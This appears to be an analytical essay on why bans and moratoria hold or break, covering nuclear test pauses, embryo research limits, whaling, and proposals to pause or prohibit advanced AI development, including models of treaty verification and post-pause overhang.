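The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, when they began to negotiate a ban. They had not agreed on any system for detecting underground explosions, and each suspected that the others would use the pause to prepare new tests. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

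The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961, nearly three weeks after construction began on the Berlin Wall. The United States followed on September 15. In October the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. Preparing a series of nuclear tests takes months, so the Soviet government had probably decided to resume well before it announced that it would.

Belief about a rival can decide the matter even if neither side wants to test. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country and testing alone is worth 6. If both countries test, each gets 4, and a country that holds back while its rival tests gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when:

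10q > 6q + 4(1 − q)

This works out to q > 0.5. A country that puts the chance at 60 percent will refrain, but it will test if its estimate falls to 40 percent, even though its preferences haven't changed. A stalled negotiation or a threatening speech can be enough to lower the estimate that far.

The present moratorium on nuclear testing began with separate decisions. The Soviet Union announced a halt in 1991, after protests over a leak at its main test site, and France and the United States followed in 1992. The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it can take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. It is still not in force, although 179 countries have ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in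 2023.

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year. Since then, three countries have tested: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017. None had joined the moratorium at the time. Of the countries that had, only France has openly broken its promise. It resumed testing in 1995 under a newly elected president, Jacques Chirac, and stopped early in 1996 after protests around the world.

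This moratorium has lasted longer than the one in 1958, even though more countries are involved. Detection is much better now. The treaty's organization runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected even North Korea's small first test. Countries with modern weapons also have less to gain from testing, because they can check their warheads with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Herzog and Parson add that a norm against testing has developed.

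The rule is less clear for very small experiments. Russia has carried out some that it considers allowed under the treaty, but critics disagree. Monitoring stations can miss explosions that small, so they cannot always rule out a violation.

In late October 2025 President Trump ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear. Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein, two arms-control specialists, point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the Department of Energy, not the Defense Department, tests nuclear weapons, and that it already does so regularly without explosions. Others thought Trump meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary didn't clarify what he meant.

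Russia threatened to resume as well. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Such an accusation can do damage even if false, because it lowers everyone's estimate of q.

More than a year after Trump's order, no country had announced a nuclear explosion. On November 15, 2026, the Russian news outlet Moskva 24 reported that the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov considered a resumption of testing possible and said Russia would respond to one. American self-interest may partly explain the continued restraint. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey 2025) said that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so China would probably learn more from another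 round.

### When disobedience happens

If obedience wore away steadily, breaches should become more common as a ban gets older. The cases here don't follow that pattern:

| Ban or rule | Breach or exit | Years since it began | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Soviet tests resume | 3 | Stalled talks, Berlin crisis |
| Gene-splicing guidelines, 1976 | Rat insulin cloning | Less than 1 | Provisional approval of a vector, race for the gene |
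| Gene-splicing guidelines, 1976 | Cline's treatments | 4 | Expert reviews against the proposal |
| French nuclear tests, 1992 | Tests resume | 3 | New president |
| Statement on heritable editing, 2015 | Birth of edited twins | 3 | Nothing obvious |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Norway resumes | 7 | Commission kept the ban despite its scientists' advice |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Japan leaves and resumes | 33 | Commission rejected Japan's proposal |

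The breaches in the first five rows all came within about four years. The two late cases concern whaling, and both countries used a legal way out. Perhaps people who badly want to break a ban do so early, while those who have complied for years look for a legal way out. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish this, but they count against the idea that obedience simply weakens over time.

Most of the breaches also followed a particular event. This is only weak evidence that the events caused them, because one can nearly always find something that happened shortly before. Several similar events led to no breach. The five largest nuclear powers did not resume testing after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, after any of North Korea's six tests, or in the year after Trump's order. A shock seems to lead to a breach mainly when the parties already distrust each other and have something to gain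 from breaking the ban first, as in 1961.

Secret breaches could follow a different pattern. The Soviet Union routinely dumped radioactive waste at sea during the voluntary moratorium of 1983, and officially denied it. A report revealed the dumping only in 1993, the same year Russia openly dumped waste in the Sea of Japan. Anyone relying on official statements would have mistaken ten years of regular breaches for obedience that suddenly ended.

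## Whether a ban becomes harder to keep as the technology advances

A ban can come under strain even if its supporters stay interested and the people it binds are willing to obey. Technology keeps changing, and progress can undo a ban in three ways:

- The banned activity gets cheaper and easier, so more people can do it and inspectors have more places to watch. CRISPR did this for heritable genome editing.
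- Someone invents a method that gives much the same result but falls outside the ban's definition.
- Permitted work keeps producing better tools and materials, so the banned activity leaps ahead once the ban ends.

Embryo research is a good test of what happens to a ban's definitions as the technology advances. The other two arguments are most developed for AI, but no government has banned advanced AI, so the evidence for them comes from models and other technologies.

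### The 14-day limit on growing embryos

Many countries forbid scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The limit dates from 1979, a year after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born. The American ethics board whose closing later froze federal funding for embryo research proposed it as a condition for allowing such research. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* recounts that keeping embryos alive outside the body was still difficult then, and that 14 days seemed more than enough. A British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock endorsed the limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

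*Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) gives biological reasons for choosing day 14. Around then the primitive streak appears, an easily visible groove that marks the line of the future body. After that an embryo apparently can't split into twins, so some people regard this as the point where an individual begins. The number was also practical. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), Warnock remarked that "everyone can count up to 14".

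For more than thirty years, the 14-day limit on embryo research restricted almost nobody, because embryos died in the laboratory after about a week. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, calls it "a truly academic issue" for most of that time. Matthews and colleagues point out that supporters of embryo research lost little by agreeing to the limit, while people who opposed all such research gave up the complete ban they wanted. Scientists' long compliance is therefore weak evidence that they would accept the limit once it restricted their work.

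In 2016, a team in the United States and another in Britain became the first to keep human embryos alive in the lab for nearly two weeks, and both stopped because of the 14-day limit. Other scientists have since grown monkey embryos for up to 21 days, which suggests that human embryos could also survive past day 14.

Researchers want to go further because they know little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when many birth defects arise. After about four weeks they can study tissue from miscarriages and abortions, but earlier material is very hard to get. Greely would therefore set the limit at four or five weeks after fertilization, when other material becomes available.

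Defenders of the limit reply that scientists have only just begun to study the second week and still have plenty to learn from it. They also argue that abandoning a compromise as soon as it starts to restrict research would suggest that scientists can't be trusted to keep one. This second argument is strong, and it applies to any ban that people accept before it restricts them in practice.

In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took growing human embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited research. Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021) describe the working group's 14-month revision in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*. Most members favored a longer limit and some dissented, but all eventually agreed to remove the prohibition. Review committees could then consider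 such projects where local law allowed them and the public broadly supported them. The revision did not change national laws, but it ended an international prohibition that had also covered countries with no law on the subject.

### Embryo models

Scientists can now also study early development without using an embryo. Under the right conditions, stem cells that can turn into any tissue arrange themselves into structures that resemble an early embryo. Researchers can make these structures, called embryo models, in large numbers, which they could never do with embryos donated by fertility patients.

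A limit in days doesn't fit these embryo models well. They don't come from a fertilized egg, so they have no obvious day zero, and some skip the first stages and start out resembling an embryo of two weeks or more. The 2021 guidelines didn't apply the 14-day limit to them and required full review only for "integrated" models, which contain both the cell types that form the embryo itself and those that form the placenta and other supporting tissues.

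That distinction lasted about four years. By 2025 researchers had made complex models that lacked some supporting tissues but still developed organized, embryo-like structures. Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, admit that science moved faster than the drafters expected. They propose dropping the distinction, reviewing every three-dimensional model, requiring a time limit for each project, and prohibiting anyone from growing a model to the point where it could survive. ISSCR revised its guidelines that year, but Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, still see gaps. For example, a laboratory could delay the special review by dividing its work among several projects.

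Australia avoided the problem because its law also covers embryos that arise without fertilization. In June 2020, after Australian researchers reported making embryo-like structures from reprogrammed adult cells, the licensing committee halted the experiments while it studied the law. As *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* recounts, the committee decided the structures were legally embryos and that the 14-day limit applied. It issued the first license in October 2022, for up to 117,010 such structures.

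This supports Greely's 2002 advice to American legislators to define cloning broadly and let an agency settle the details. But the halt and licensing process delayed Australian researchers for more than two years over structures that most biologists don't consider equivalent to embryos. Most other countries have not followed Australia, according to *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, 2026), although a Dutch proposal would also count some models as embryos.

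Embryo models may weaken the 14-day limit, but they also reduce the pressure to change it if they can answer the questions that make researchers want older embryos. So far they can answer those questions only in part, because scientists need real embryos to check whether the models are accurate.

### Proposals for a longer limit

Official advisers have moved toward a longer limit on human embryo research. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an influential British ethics body, recommended 30 days after its own review. The two extra days would give scientists a better chance of seeing the neural tube close, the step that forms the basis of the brain and spinal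 cord. Researchers going beyond day 14 would have to justify a time limit for each project, and the regulator would enforce that limit.

*伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026) reports that the council's working group, which had held discussions with 110 members of the public, also considered 56 days but found less public support for it. The article quotes Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Arizona State University, who objects that a promise of new discoveries doesn't justify removing an ethical boundary. Some experiments on people would certainly produce useful knowledge but are still forbidden.

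Nobody knows yet whether Parliament will act. If it does, it will have had a long review and evidence about public opinion, so it would be hard to attribute the change to neglect. Opponents could still call it erosion, since the streak and the limit on twinning are the same as in 1984 and what has changed is mainly what laboratories can do. Scientific progress has created pressure to change the British limit, but the limit has survived for ten years since scientists nearly reached it.

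### Two calls to stop AI

Falling costs are a more serious problem when a single violation could do great harm, which is the worry about advanced AI. This risk affects how long a ban could last.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July. Within about a year, several of OpenAI's rivals had models roughly as good as GPT-4.

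In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The prohibition would have no end date and would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, as well as "strong public buy-in". Governments haven't adopted this proposal either. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to put it into practice, but acknowledged that the political will for one did not exist.

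The 2023 pause would have needed renewal after six months, whereas the 2025 prohibition would be a standing ban. It would not lapse if a renewal deadline were missed, but it might have to last for decades. The signers also did not say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

Under the draft treaty, nobody could use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a secret attempt would be hard to hide. But better algorithms keep reducing the number required. If a model needs N chips today, the largest unmonitored cluster has n, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the model will fit in the unmonitored cluster after:

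t = ln(N / n) / ln(g)

Estimates of g range from 3 to 60. The table shows the result for n = 16, assuming the chips and the length of the training run stay the same. The last row uses a made-up figure for progress under a strict ban on research.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Starting from 10,000 chips | Starting from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 60 | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
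| By a factor of 3 | 5.9 years | 8.0 years |
| By a factor of 1.2 | 35 years | 48 years |

Advances in the technology would barely affect a six-month pause, but they would make a ban lasting decades harder to keep. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms. Such a restriction is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people can do this research on a small computer.

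### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that see no need to restrain AI now will still be able to do so if they later want to. Barnett helped write the draft treaty and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting advanced AI.

The argument assumes that governments would control AI by limiting training, since training takes a huge cluster while running a finished model takes only a few chips. It also assumes that restraint must be worldwide and that rivals must be able to check on each other. Its definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could cause a catastrophe itself, do a lot to help build another model that would, or be modified to do either. This broad definition makes it easier to conclude that time is short.

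Barnett lists fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint and judges how reversible each would be:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need less computing power; training a dangerous model; releasing one; releasing one that can run and spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
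| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Most of the technical losses are harder to undo than most of the political ones. A government can change its mind about inspections, but it can't make people forget an algorithm. It also can't prove to a rival that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves many copies and a copy is easy to keep. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap drive.

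Barnett offers mostly reasoned judgments, with no formal model, no probabilities and no date by which the window will close. Barnett says nobody knows where the points of no return are and concludes that governments should act early. A skeptic could reply that the same argument could have been made five years ago and could be made again five years from now, whatever happens in between.

Other facts make a ban easier to enforce. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Technology can also help inspectors, as better detection did for the nuclear test moratorium. Barnett, for example, wants governments to require chips that report their own location. Such measures would cost far less than a halt, so a government could adopt them even if it doubted the rest of the argument.

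### How long two rivals could keep a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that have already agreed to pause AI development while continuing safety research. One is six months behind the other. In the model, the country that is behind gets about 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

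Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their total computing power doubles every six months. The gap in what their AI can do stays the same, but a country that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster, so the other country has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

Inspections have to make up for the lost time. Suppose inspectors would find a secret program at an average rate of m per month, and w is the number of months in which a discovery would still be useful. Cheating doesn't pay if:

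m × w ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R))

Here C is a country's payoff if both keep the pause, T is its payoff if it cheats successfully, and R is its payoff if both race. Gan sets these at 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0, which makes the right side 0.383. Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27m, and keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Inspection rate needed | Worth paying for? |
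|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, a pause becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months. If the country that is behind has as much computing power as the leader, no agreement is possible at the original inspection cost. For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years.

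The dates depend heavily on invented numbers. Gan says that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and calls the dates conditional results rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the model's own main scenario, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If an unrestrained race by a single country carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the agreement fails almost immediately.

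The standard for success is also low, because at the start of the pause, the inspection rate that makes cheating unprofitable would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. Governments worried about human extinction would probably want better odds. By the same formulas, a 90 percent chance of catching a cheater within 12 months requires an inspection rate of 0.19. That is more than three times the highest rate either country would accept, so on these assumptions the agreement would fail on the first day.

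However, being overtaken during the pause may matter less than Gan assumes in the model. In Gan's simulation, a country that cheats from the start passes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. The cheater wins only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use.

The model's most important assumption is that computing power keeps growing. If it stopped, the time needed to catch up would not shrink, and the ban would not become harder to keep for this reason. The draft treaty would send new chips only to monitored data centers, so the relevant number may be how many chips a cheater could hide or seize, which could grow much more slowly than the total. Countries might also build fewer chips during a pause. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out such changes in investment and also leaves out repeated renewals,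 which could make cooperation easier.

The general point is more convincing than the dates. A rule such as "detect cheating within a year" could be good enough when a pause begins but useless two years later, even if both sides have obeyed it. Negotiators would need inspections that get stricter over time or a limit on the growth of computing power.

### Catching up after a pause

Growing computing power could also cause a sudden leap in AI when a pause ends. Suppose governments stop AI progress for five years while chips keep improving. Once the pause ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and AI might leap to where it would have been without the pause. People who study AI call this potential an overhang. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would double once during a six-month pause but grow about a thousandfold in five years. A sudden leap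 could be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have less time to study each new generation of models.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search for technologies that progressed steadily, paused because of an outside cause such as a law or a war, and then grew rapidly back to the old trend because of better inputs. The search covered several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time.

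The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a record in 1947, did not really resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Few people were spending money on record-breaking cars, so engineers might have adopted jet engines sooner in a more important technology.

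Fiber-optic cables fit the pattern better, because progress paused and then returned fully to trend. But it paused because the next generation of cables needed three technical improvements at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, when engineers found new designs, so both cases are weak evidence about what happens after a ban.

Manufacturing improved during Prohibition. AI Impacts could not find comparable alcohol prices from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after repeal than before Prohibition, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Advocates of nuclear power hope that looser rules would bring construction costs back to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to drop to where they would be now if that decade's decline had continued.

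AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such leaps are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with rules, as happened with gene splicing. Investors and skilled workers leave a banned field and may not come back quickly. Progress in the field's inputs may also slow if companies in the field were major buyers of them. This last reason matters for AI because AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, whereas record-breaking cars had no effect on the market for jet engines.

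The search is evidence that a leap is not the normal result of a pause, but it can't rule one out. Most of the graphs probably showed technologies that nobody had banned, and AI Impacts doesn't count how many had a pause with an outside cause. If only a handful did, one partial leap among them would not suggest that leaps are especially rare. Most of the cases in the data also differ from a short worldwide pause on AI that is lifted completely, with chipmakers improving their products for other customers in the meantime.

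A pause could still be worthwhile even if AI leapt ahead afterwards. In Gan's model, developers restart with more computing power, but also with what they have learned about safety. The chance of catastrophe in the model is 80 percent if both countries race. If both pause for 24 months, it falls to 7 percent, provided the first country to finish somehow also removes the danger from the other's program. If the other country instead completes its program, the chance is still 79 percent.
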